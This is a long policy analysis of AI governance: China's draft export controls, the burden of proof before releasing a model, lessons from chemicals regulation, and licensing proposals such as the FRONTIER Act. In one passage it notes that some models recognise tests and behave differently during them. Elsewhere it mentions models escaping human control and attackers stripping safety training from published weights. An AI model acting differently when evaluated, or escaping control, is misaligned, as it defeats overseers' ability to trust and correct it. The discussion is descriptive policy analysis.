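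ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported that no Chinese model released by 20 October appeared to have reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest training runs had used about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models had crossed the parameter threshold, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

The two measures diverge because Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build models that use only a small part of the network for each task. Such a model can have many parameters but need relatively little computation to train. ChinaTalk notes that a developer could also design a model to stay just below 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test might still cover that model, but the draft does not specify whose rankings count, and the organisations that rank models often disagree.

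Two exemptions remove much of what the draft would otherwise cover. One is for AI technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or an academic paper. The other is for customers abroad who use a restricted model through an app, a website or a connection to the developer's servers, or who run a lightweight version on their own device. Deploying a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company using its own overseas data centre might receive an automatic licence.

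The Ministry of Commerce said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, also gives the aim of stopping core technologies from leaving the country. The entries reflect both purposes. The ban on malicious code concerns danger to the public. A test based on parameters or popularity does more to protect a commercial asset, since a model can be large and widely used without being especially harmful.

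### Registration before the catalogue changes

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must register the export with the Ministry of Commerce beforehand, even if the export had already begun. The duty applies to four kinds of transaction:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, as in a sale of intellectual property;
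- licensing technology in China for use abroad, including licences of intellectual property or weights;
- transferring ownership or control of technology in China to a foreign entity; and
- anything else that the ministry specifies.

Registration lets the ministry see what companies are exporting before it decides what to license, but it is not a request for permission. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that included such a step. The third trigger resembles Meta's December 2025 deal to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the final catalogue, they could require an export licence for a similar sale.

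The duty may also apply to patents. A company that sells a Chinese patent on an AI training method to a foreign buyer transfers intellectual property, but the method is already public in the patent, and public technology is exempt from the proposed controls. It is not clear from the announcement whether the duty covers such a sale. Ting Peng, a Chinese trade lawyer quoted by The National, advises companies to check whether acquisitions, reorganisations of intellectual property and international licences require registration.

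Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 1 and 3 December, still describe a proposal, although both firms may have written before comments closed. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies, but the proposed bans and licence requirements have no legal force.

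### One model under both systems

Suppose a developer has a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on ordinary public data. The model finds software flaws better than any open-weight model. The table shows how each set of rules would treat it if the developer were American or Chinese.

| What the developer does | US rule of 2025 (not enforced) | US directive of June 2026 (withdrawn), if applied to this model | China's draft of October 2026 |
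|---|---|---|---|
| Lets a foreign customer use the model on servers at home | No licence | Licence | No licence for a restricted model |
| Sends the weights to a customer's data centre abroad | Licence, unless the customer comes from a listed partner and stores them securely | Licence | Licence |
| Copies the weights to its own data centre abroad | No licence if storage is secure and outside countries such as China | Licence | Licence, possibly automatic |
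| Lets a foreign employee at home work with the weights | No licence for a permanent employee | Licence | Not among the listed triggers for registration |
| Publishes the weights | No licence | Probably a licence | Unclear for a first release; possibly an automatic licence |

The June directive and the Chinese draft differ most on hosted access. The Chinese draft exempts it, which makes sense if the aim is to protect technology, because the customer gets answers while the developer keeps the weights. But the exemption does little to protect a hospital abroad if a customer uses the model to attack its network. The June directive addressed that danger, but it treated the hospital's security staff the same way as the attacker. A developer that hosts its model can usually do better than either approach by closing the accounts of customers who misuse it.

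China's exemption may be narrower than it looks. The ministry's statement, as Akin reports it, refers to access to *restricted* models. It does not clearly exempt hosted access to a technology on the prohibited list, such as a tool for generating malicious code. If the final rules prohibited foreign access to such a tool, China would treat hosted access much as Lutnick did in his letter, though for a smaller class of systems.

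The two countries' rules on open weights also leave different gaps. The 2025 American rule let a developer publish weights that it could not have sent to a single foreign customer. China's draft exempts weights that are already public, but the exemption does not yet apply to a company about to publish a new model. The ministry's mention of automatic licences for open-source technology suggests that it might treat a first release as an export and normally approve it. ChinaTalk found a further hint in the registration form, which includes a question about exports without a contract. An automatic licence would not stop a dangerous release, but requiring an application would give officials a chance to notice one.

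### Once equivalent weights are public

The value of any of these controls depends on what people can already download. Hoefer says a government can control only models that give an adversary something it could not get elsewhere, which he calls the incremental-risk approach, or it can control every model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. The 2025 rule mostly took the incremental approach by exempting closed models that were no better than open ones. Anthropic used the same reasoning in June when it said other models could already do what had alarmed officials.

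If someone publishes the weights of a model that finds software flaws as well as a developer's closed model does, an attacker in any country can download it, remove much of its safety training, and use it without a company monitoring the prompts. Refusing an export licence for the closed model would deny that attacker very little, and foreign security firms would lose a product they would have paid for.

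The closed model may still be easier to use. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model need 2 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. But an attacker could rent the hardware or find a company that hosts the published model.

Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the broader approach too easily. A government cannot take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is truly new may mean acting too late. The broader approach would also be easier for officials to apply, because they would not need to keep track of every other model in the world. The irreversibility argument is convincing for weights, since nobody can recall a copy. It is weaker for hosted access, which a company can cut off, as Anthropic did worldwide at short notice. Even then, a customer keeps any exploit or training data it has already obtained.

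An export control is therefore most effective before equivalent weights appear, and the time it gains helps only if people use it to repair software. The exemption of 26 June came close to allowing this by giving Mythos 5 to organisations that defend critical infrastructure while the general restriction remained. But a hospital in Canada runs much of the same software, and its security staff still had no access unless they worked for a listed partner.

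Neither government controls how long the period lasts. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and an American licence for closed weights loses much of its value whenever one of those models catches up. American controls would be more effective if China's final rules made its developers slower to publish. At first, however, the draft may lead them to publish sooner, because it exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk observes that this gives a company with a model above the thresholds a reason to release the weights before the rules become final.

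## Who should have to prove what before a model may be sold?

The case for making a developer justify a model before selling it is strongest when nobody could undo a mistake, as when the developer publishes the weights. But a burden of justification involves three separate choices:

- **Who must produce the evidence?** A government can make the developer test the model or leave the testing to its own officials.
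- **How strong must the evidence be?** The developer might have to show only that it ran certain tests, or that serious harm is very unlikely.
- **What happens if the evidence is inconclusive?** The model can go on sale anyway or stay off the market.

A legislature can combine these in different ways. It could make the company with the exploit-writing model produce the evidence by paying for tests, but let it sell the model unless the results revealed a clear danger. The European moral exclusion from patents favours the applicant on all three points, since objectors must supply substantiated evidence and lose if that evidence falls short.

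### Unlawfulness by default

Governments usually presume that a company's AI is legal and investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) proposed reversing this presumption through "unlawfulness by default". A developer would assess the risks of its own system before launch and certify the result. If the assessment showed a high risk, the developer would need approval from a strict regulator, such as a data protection authority.

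The two law professors later developed the idea into a licence. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, would require a developer to show five things:

- **Security:** the system does not expose people to digital or physical danger.
- **Non-discrimination:** it does not treat people unfairly because of characteristics such as race or sex.
- **Accuracy:** its data are correct and its results are accurate enough for its purpose.
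- **Appropriateness:** the purpose justifies using the technology. Malgieri and Pasquale might allow facial recognition to find terrorists, but not to fine speeding drivers.
- **Correctability:** people can contest its decisions and have mistakes put right.

Much of the content comes from the principles of European data protection law, and readers have to infer the meaning of the last two requirements partly from examples. Malgieri and Pasquale also distinguish justification from explanation. A bank could explain exactly how its software scored a borrower and still be unable to justify using her medical history.

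Malgieri and Pasquale favor checks before launch partly because a later ban can hurt users. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, which distressed some people who had come to depend on them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that with earlier checks it would not have had to choose between two harms.

Under the proposal, regulators would start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people, and might let existing applications continue without a new licence. The proposal defines "high-risk" as the draft EU AI Act did, covering AI in products such as cars and medical devices and in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. The article is not entirely consistent about scope, because one part applies the duty to all AI systems while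 the conclusion limits it to high-risk ones.

The five requirements suit software that makes decisions about people better than they suit dangerous capabilities. A model that writes exploits could be secure, unbiased and accurate, and its accuracy would make it more dangerous. The appropriateness requirement would cover some of the problem, and Malgieri and Pasquale want restrictions on AI that automates attempts to break into websites. A licence for dangerous models would still need to require that the developer has limited the harm other people could do with the model.

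### When the default changes the decision

Suppose the company with the exploit-writing model wants to release it. The figures here are invented. Over five years the model would bring benefits worth $2 billion, mostly because defenders would find and repair flaws, but it might also cause one incident costing $100 billion. If *B* is the benefit, *p* the probability of the incident and *L* the loss, release is worthwhile on average when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, which here means when *p* is below 2%.

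The default rule changes the decision only when the evidence leaves *p* on either side of that figure:

| Range of *p* that fits the evidence | If the government must prove danger | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | Release | Release |
| 0.5% to 5% | Release | No release |
| 3% to 8% | No release | No release |

In the middle case, suppose the true probability is either 0.5% or 5%. If it is 0.5%, the expected loss is $0.5 billion, so a wrong refusal gives up a net gain of $1.5 billion. If it is 5%, the expected loss is $5 billion, so a wrong approval costs a net $3 billion. A wrong approval costs twice as much as a wrong refusal, so refusal is the better default if the chance that 5% is correct is more than one in three.

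The two mistakes also harm different people. Wrongly refusing a model harms the company, but also, for example, a hospital whose software the model could have repaired. When a model is wrongly approved, the people harmed may never have dealt with the company, and the company might not have to compensate them.

So far the example treats the decision as final. Suppose instead that six more months of testing would reveal which probability is correct, with a one in four chance that it is 5%. If the benefits and the risk are spread evenly over the five years, a six-month delay loses a tenth of the net gain.

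| Decision | Net value if *p* is 0.5% | Net value if *p* is 5% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $1.5 billion | −$3 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Wait, then publish only if *p* is 0.5% | $1.35 billion | 0 | $1.01 billion |
| Host the model now, and withdraw it after six months if *p* is 5% | $1.5 billion | −$0.3 billion | $1.05 billion |

Publishing now is worthwhile on average, but waiting is worth more than twice as much because the company can still decide against release. Hosting is slightly better than waiting because the company can withdraw the model. With these figures, publishing now is better than waiting only if the chance that the higher probability is correct is below about 5%, while hosting is better than waiting as long as that chance is below one in three.

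The calculation makes optimistic assumptions about both testing and hosting. Testing may not give a clear answer in six months, and customers keep any exploits they obtained before the company withdrew the model.

### "No data, no market"

Industrial chemicals, like AI models, can have dangers that are hard to see at first, and governments have tried putting the burden of proof on regulators and on companies. In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left most of the burden with the Environmental Protection Agency. In 2007, the European Union's REACH regulation, with its slogan "no data, no market", moved much of it to companies.

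Under the original American law, a company planning to make a new chemical had to hand over any safety data it had but did not have to run tests. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, found that only about 15% of companies' notices included health and safety data. An earlier GAO report concluded that the EPA's reviews gave "limited assurance" of finding a risk before a chemical went on sale.

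The law was weaker still on older chemicals. About 62,000 were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and Congress gave the agency no mandate to work through them (Bergeson and Engler, 2026, *TSCA Chemical Safety a Sisyphean Journey*). To order tests, the EPA first had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was substantial. *Not That Innocent*, by the environmental campaign group EDF, calls this a Catch-22, because the government needed evidence of a possible risk before it could demand evidence about the risk. According to GAO, a rule requiring tests could take two to ten years, and by 2007 the EPA had required them for about 200 existing chemicals.

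Even when the EPA had good evidence of a risk, it had to choose the least burdensome restriction that would address it. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the agency's asbestos ban for failing to meet that standard, and the agency then largely gave up trying to ban existing chemicals. Congress relaxed the standard in 2016. But Botos compared the reform bills with REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, and found that none of them made industry responsible for producing data and assessing risk as REACH did.

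REACH requires a company to register any chemical it makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year, and to submit more data for larger quantities. Some chemicals of very high concern also need authorisation. To get it, the company must show that it can control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) puts the cost of the first two rounds of registration at €2.3–2.6 billion, compared with a forecast of €1.7 billion. It projects potential benefits of €50 billion for health over 30 years and €50 billion for the environment over 25 years. Most people interviewed for a related study expected health and environmental benefits but could not yet give examples. Umweltbundesamt (2021), a review for Germany's environment agency, found that researchers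 had concentrated on costs and left gaps in the evidence on benefits.

The evidence for particular restrictions is firmer. The European Commission estimates that nine of them bring health and environmental benefits of more than €380 million a year at a cost of about €170 million. But these figures only partly support reversing the burden of proof, because under REACH the authorities still have to make the case for a restriction, though companies' data can help them do so. In one survey, 53% of companies said that REACH had led them to manage workplace risks better.

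The main weakness of REACH is the quality of its data. EEB and HEAL (2022), two campaign groups, point out that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) cannot judge whether data are adequate and reliable when a company registers a chemical. A company can therefore enter the market with a complete file that does not establish safety. Umweltbundesamt (2020) found that a significant share of files did not meet the legal requirements, and the European Commission accepts that some very hazardous substances remain unidentified as a result. ECHA reports that in one enforcement project, inspectors mostly gave offending companies advice, and fines and criminal complaints were rare.

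These problems persist. The Commission abandoned its plan for a full revision of REACH in April 2026, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). A campaigner quoted in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) says that more than ten years can pass between the first signs that a substance is dangerous and a restriction.

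An AI rule that copied REACH registration would make developers submit test results but wouldn't ensure that anyone checked them before release. The self-assessment in Malgieri and Pasquale's 2022 proposal has a similar weakness, because the regulator would never review a system whose developer underrated its risk. They also suggest letting existing applications continue, which could repeat the American mistake of letting older chemicals stay on the market without review. The problem would last longer for published weights, which can circulate indefinitely, than for hosted models, which tend to go out of use within a few years.

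### The dispute over precaution

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every choice, including regulation, carries risks. A regulator that must avoid any action that might cause serious harm cannot approve the exploit-writing model, which might help an attacker shut down a hospital. It also cannot refuse the model, because an attacker might use a flaw that the model would have found. Either option seems cautious only to people who ignore its dangers.

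This is a good objection to any rule that counts only the harm from release. It does not defeat a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer but lets it cite the model's benefits, as a company can when it seeks authorisation under REACH. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophic risks if regulators also consider the downsides of those precautions. A regulator may still undervalue a model's benefits, because the public will blame it for an attack but will rarely notice a repair that nobody made because the model was unavailable.

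Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, objects to requiring approval by default. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. Nobody can list the benefits of uses not yet invented, so regulators who must approve a technology in advance will always underestimate them. Society also learns to manage a technology by using it, and rules based on worst cases prevent that learning. Most software, including the early internet, developed without anyone's approval.

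Thierer is right that trial and error suits most AI products, because developers can correct their mistakes. It is a poor method when a single error could cost $100 billion or when nobody can recall the product. A company can still learn from use by hosting a model for a limited group before deciding whether to publish it. The history of American chemicals law also suggests that allowing sales by default does not always produce knowledge, because a company that could sell a chemical without testing it had little reason to pay for a test that might end its sales.

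Another objection is that no developer can prove a model is safe. Users can give it an unlimited variety of instructions, connect it to new tools or train it further, and no set of tests can cover every combination. A duty to prove safety would therefore amount to a ban, and officials could use it to block any model they disliked.

Safety laws seldom demand certainty. REACH requires adequate control of the risk, and the EU AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable. Engineers often work to a similar standard, reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they were worth. A standard for AI models must be specific enough for developers to know beforehand what evidence would satisfy it.

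The burden would also favour large companies. *What it takes to prepare and maintain a REACH registration dossier*, by the European chemical industry association Cefic, puts the average cost of a dossier at between €50,000 and €2 million. A frontier laboratory could easily pay that much for tests, but a start-up might not be able to. Large companies can also help to write the standards. Some leading AI developers want licensing, as Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge, and their support should make a legislature suspicious.

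Malgieri and Pasquale would answer this objection by making the rules depend on a company's size. But they concede that a small company's system can be very risky, so they prefer lighter duties to exemptions. For dangerous capabilities, it would be better to base the duty on what the model can do. Most start-ups would then have nothing to prove. A start-up that built on a model someone else had tested could reuse that evidence for whatever it had not changed, much as REACH makes companies share data. Some start-ups with dangerous products would still have to give up or sell themselves to a larger company, which would reduce competition.

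### What a developer could show today

Capability tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. A model that breaks into a test network has the capability, but when a model fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, and another group might succeed with better tools. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

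Tests of safeguards have a statistical limit. If a model refuses all of 3,000 independent attempts to misuse it, testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than one such attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If the true success rate were just under that, a million attempts would still succeed nearly 1,000 times. Attackers would also look for the weakest point and share what worked, so their attempts would not resemble a random sample.

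A developer can combine its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long prepared safety cases. Developers of many AI models could argue that their model is too weak to cause large-scale harm, even with expert help. Current tests can support that conclusion if the model falls well short of the dangerous level and independent testers have tried hard to improve its performance.

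The company with the exploit-writing model can't argue this, because its model is meant to write exploits. It would have to rely on controls, such as checking customers' identities, limiting use to systems they own, monitoring requests and closing accounts quickly. These controls are imperfect, as the 2025 attacks through Claude showed, but they might justify selling access to a few security firms whose identity and work the company can verify.

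No current test could establish that the chance of a $100 billion incident is below 2%. The chance depends on who will attack, how many targets they will find and how quickly defenders will respond, and nobody has much experience of such incidents involving AI. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that a model's controls withstood a specified amount of expert attack, but it would have to judge whether that was enough.

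If the company published the weights, it would lose nearly all of these controls. It could then argue only that publication would add little danger because people could already download an equally capable model. The first developer to publish a model that capable could not make this argument.

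## How would a government licence to release a model work?

A licensing law would make it illegal to release certain AI models until a public authority approved them. The United States has no such law. Its leading bills would let developers release models without permission, but would allow officials or a judge to stop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The European Union can also restrict a model after release, while China requires many public AI services to get approval before they launch.

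### From application to withdrawal

American companies cannot sell a drug, put an aircraft design into service or run a nuclear reactor until a federal agency approves it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use these three systems as templates for regulating AI. Both authors favour restricting dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposes requiring approval for the largest AI projects before training and again before deployment.

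For the company with the exploit-writing model, the process might run like this:

1. **Coverage.** The regulator defines which models need a licence. It can set a limit on training computation, which a developer can estimate before the model exists. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers could fall below the limit and still be dangerous, so the regulator would also need a test of capability.
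2. **Application.** Before training, the company describes the planned model, how it will protect the weights, and what test results would make it stop.
3. **Testing.** The company and independent testers measure how well the trained model attacks networks, and try to defeat its safeguards.
4. **Decision.** The regulator compares the evidence with a published standard. The law has to set a deadline and say whether the model may go on sale if the regulator misses it.
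5. **Conditions.** The regulator might let the company host the model for security firms it has checked, but forbid it to publish the weights.
6. **Appeal.** The company can challenge a refusal before a tribunal or a court. Judges can readily check whether the regulator followed its own rules, but they are less able to re-examine technical evidence.
7. **Monitoring.** The company reports attacks, thefts and newly discovered capabilities. It applies again before a major change, such as letting the model control other software.
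8. **Withdrawal.** If the risk turns out to be too high, the regulator suspends the licence and the company switches the model off.

Because withdrawal achieves little once the weights are public, publication should require much stronger evidence than hosted access.

### What carries over from drug approval

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, compares AI licensing with drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a history of the agency. He and Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments plus a licence that depends at least partly on the results. Some features of this approach suit AI. A company that cannot sell a product without evidence has a reason to pay for the evidence. Drug companies also test a new medicine on a few people before testing it on thousands, and an AI developer could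 widen access to a hosted model in the same way.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

First, a model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug is a fixed substance that a patient takes at a set dose for a named illness. A developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, and it may then be able to do things that nobody tested. Salvador notes that the FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, but each has a defined medical purpose, so the regulator knows what to test.

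Regulators also know less about the possible harms of a frontier model than about those of a drug. A drug trial can estimate how often a side effect occurs, but officials licensing a model may not know which harms to look for. Unlike patients in a trial, who don't try to make the drug fail, attackers will adapt to whatever safeguards the officials approve.

The remaining two reasons concern what happens after release. Harm from a model can reach people who never used it, and copies of the model can spread too. Several companies may also share responsibility, since one can train a model, another modify it, and a third build a product on it.

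Carpenter and Ezell recommend that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve their tests first. Salvador is more favourable to approval and wants governments to start preparing for it urgently. These positions are compatible if a government starts with the capabilities it can test reasonably well, such as breaking into a network.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte has spent years seeking AI rules that his party,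 which dislikes intervening in business, could accept.

The bill would license inspectors and leave developers free to release models without a licence. A developer's duties would grow with its size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it no later than its release, including the results of any risk assessments. They must also tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
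- A developer that has earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years must also register, publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A developer that has earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in that time must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization".

The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help from the model, not publicly available elsewhere, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model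 commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from human control.

Suppose the company with the exploit-writing model is large enough to need a verifier and wants to publish the weights. The verifier decides that the safeguards are inadequate and recommends changes. The company has 14 days to reply with the steps it has taken or plans to take, but the bill does not require it to wait for approval. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but the company could lawfully publish the weights before the Secretary responded.

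The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The procedure has two steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. It has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the case.
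2. The Secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation can bring ten years in prison.

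An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer, but not someone who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone.

### When a risk counts as imminent

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online essay, similarly complains that the government can act only on very large dangers, even though three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require no actual harm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* approves of this limit because it leaves most of the work to specialists outside government.

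The gap may be smaller than these readings suggest. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a probability of harm. Under a literal reading, the risk must be present, but the harm could be months away. In the earlier example of a model with benefits worth $2 billion and a possible incident costing $100 billion, a 3% chance of the incident over five years would be too high, so a verifier should find the safeguards inadequate. The Secretary could argue that the risk is present and stop the release. The developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Congress could settle this by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

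The bill also barely describes the office that would carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the duties of the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the verifiers and review every incident report from a developer. The bill creates the post in a one-sentence definition. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and have to consult them before issuing an order, but could ignore their advice. A Secretary who wanted to protect or punish a developer would therefore face little resistance inside the department.

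### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was showing members of Congress its own AI safety bill. The text is private, so its terms are known from press and law firm reports, including CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
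| Developers that need regular outside review | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Those that train very large models and have over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending, according to the framework behind the draft |
| What the developer must produce | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and access for a licensed verifier | Safety tests, a safety plan, a report on each new model, and access for a registered evaluator |
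| What the government must show to stop a model | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale |
| Causes that count | Several kinds of weapon, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, or loss of control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or loss of control |
| Who can stop it | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to later court review | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |

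Both proposals require the developer to produce evidence and allow it to release the model if the evidence is inconclusive. They differ mainly in who must act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary stops the model and the developer has to seek its return, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model stays available until the government persuades a judge. Judges can act within days in an emergency, but the department would first have to prepare a case that an outsider could follow.

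Anthropic has an interest in these terms because it would be subject to the law, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out, and because the June export directive forced it to suspend two models for nearly three weeks. Under its draft, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it could do so only through the judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

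The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government might still issue another export directive for a different reason, such as espionage.

Both bills would also override some state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. A single national standard would be simpler for developers, but if the federal verifiers proved weak, states could no longer respond by imposing stricter audit and reporting duties.

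WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two other proposals in Congress: the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down, and a planned bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and possibly a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). None of the federal proposals had become law by the time of Tam's autumn survey, *United States*.

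### The voluntary review of new models

The federal government does review some models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary process with four parts:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models".
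2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building falls into that group.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose the partners that will get early access, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

An earlier version of the executive order allowed 90 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May because of worries about American competitiveness, then shortened the period.

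The order does not let the government refuse a release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process will miss models if developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

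Developers may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved organisations while officials looked into security concerns, according to press reports cited by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The firm doubts that the review is voluntary in practice, because the government had just used export controls against Anthropic. OpenAI could have refused, but it had reason to fear similar controls.

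A developer that takes part can still receive such a letter. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had given the government an early look at its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks before the June directive arrived. The limit in Section 3(c) applies only to Section 3 of the order, so it does not restrict the government's export powers.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) also notes that the order, though voluntary in form, sets up a lasting review system. A later administration could make that system compulsory if Congress gave it the power. Mark and Scher expect courts to require new legislation for approval regulation, because judges want clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance.

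An official said over the summer that the review framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had still not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. No official text appears to have made it mandatory since. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the companies will hire outside auditors by the end of December and adopt minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027.

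An informal system like this can protect developers less than a licence would. A developer asked to delay a model has no published standard to meet, no deadline for a final answer and no formal decision to appeal. The public also cannot tell whether officials found a danger, missed one, or had some other reason to intervene.

### European and Chinese powers

The European Union does not require approval for a general-purpose model, but the European Commission can restrict one. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect its weights and report serious incidents.

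The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can then ask the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and where necessary to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. A developer that refuses a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

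The Commission does not have to prove that more than 50 people are in imminent danger, so it can act earlier than the American government could under either bill. It still has to find the problem and justify intervening, usually after the model is on the market.

China's rules come closer to a licence. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In law this is a registration, but in practice the regulator examines the service and has to accept the filing before the service opens to the public. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

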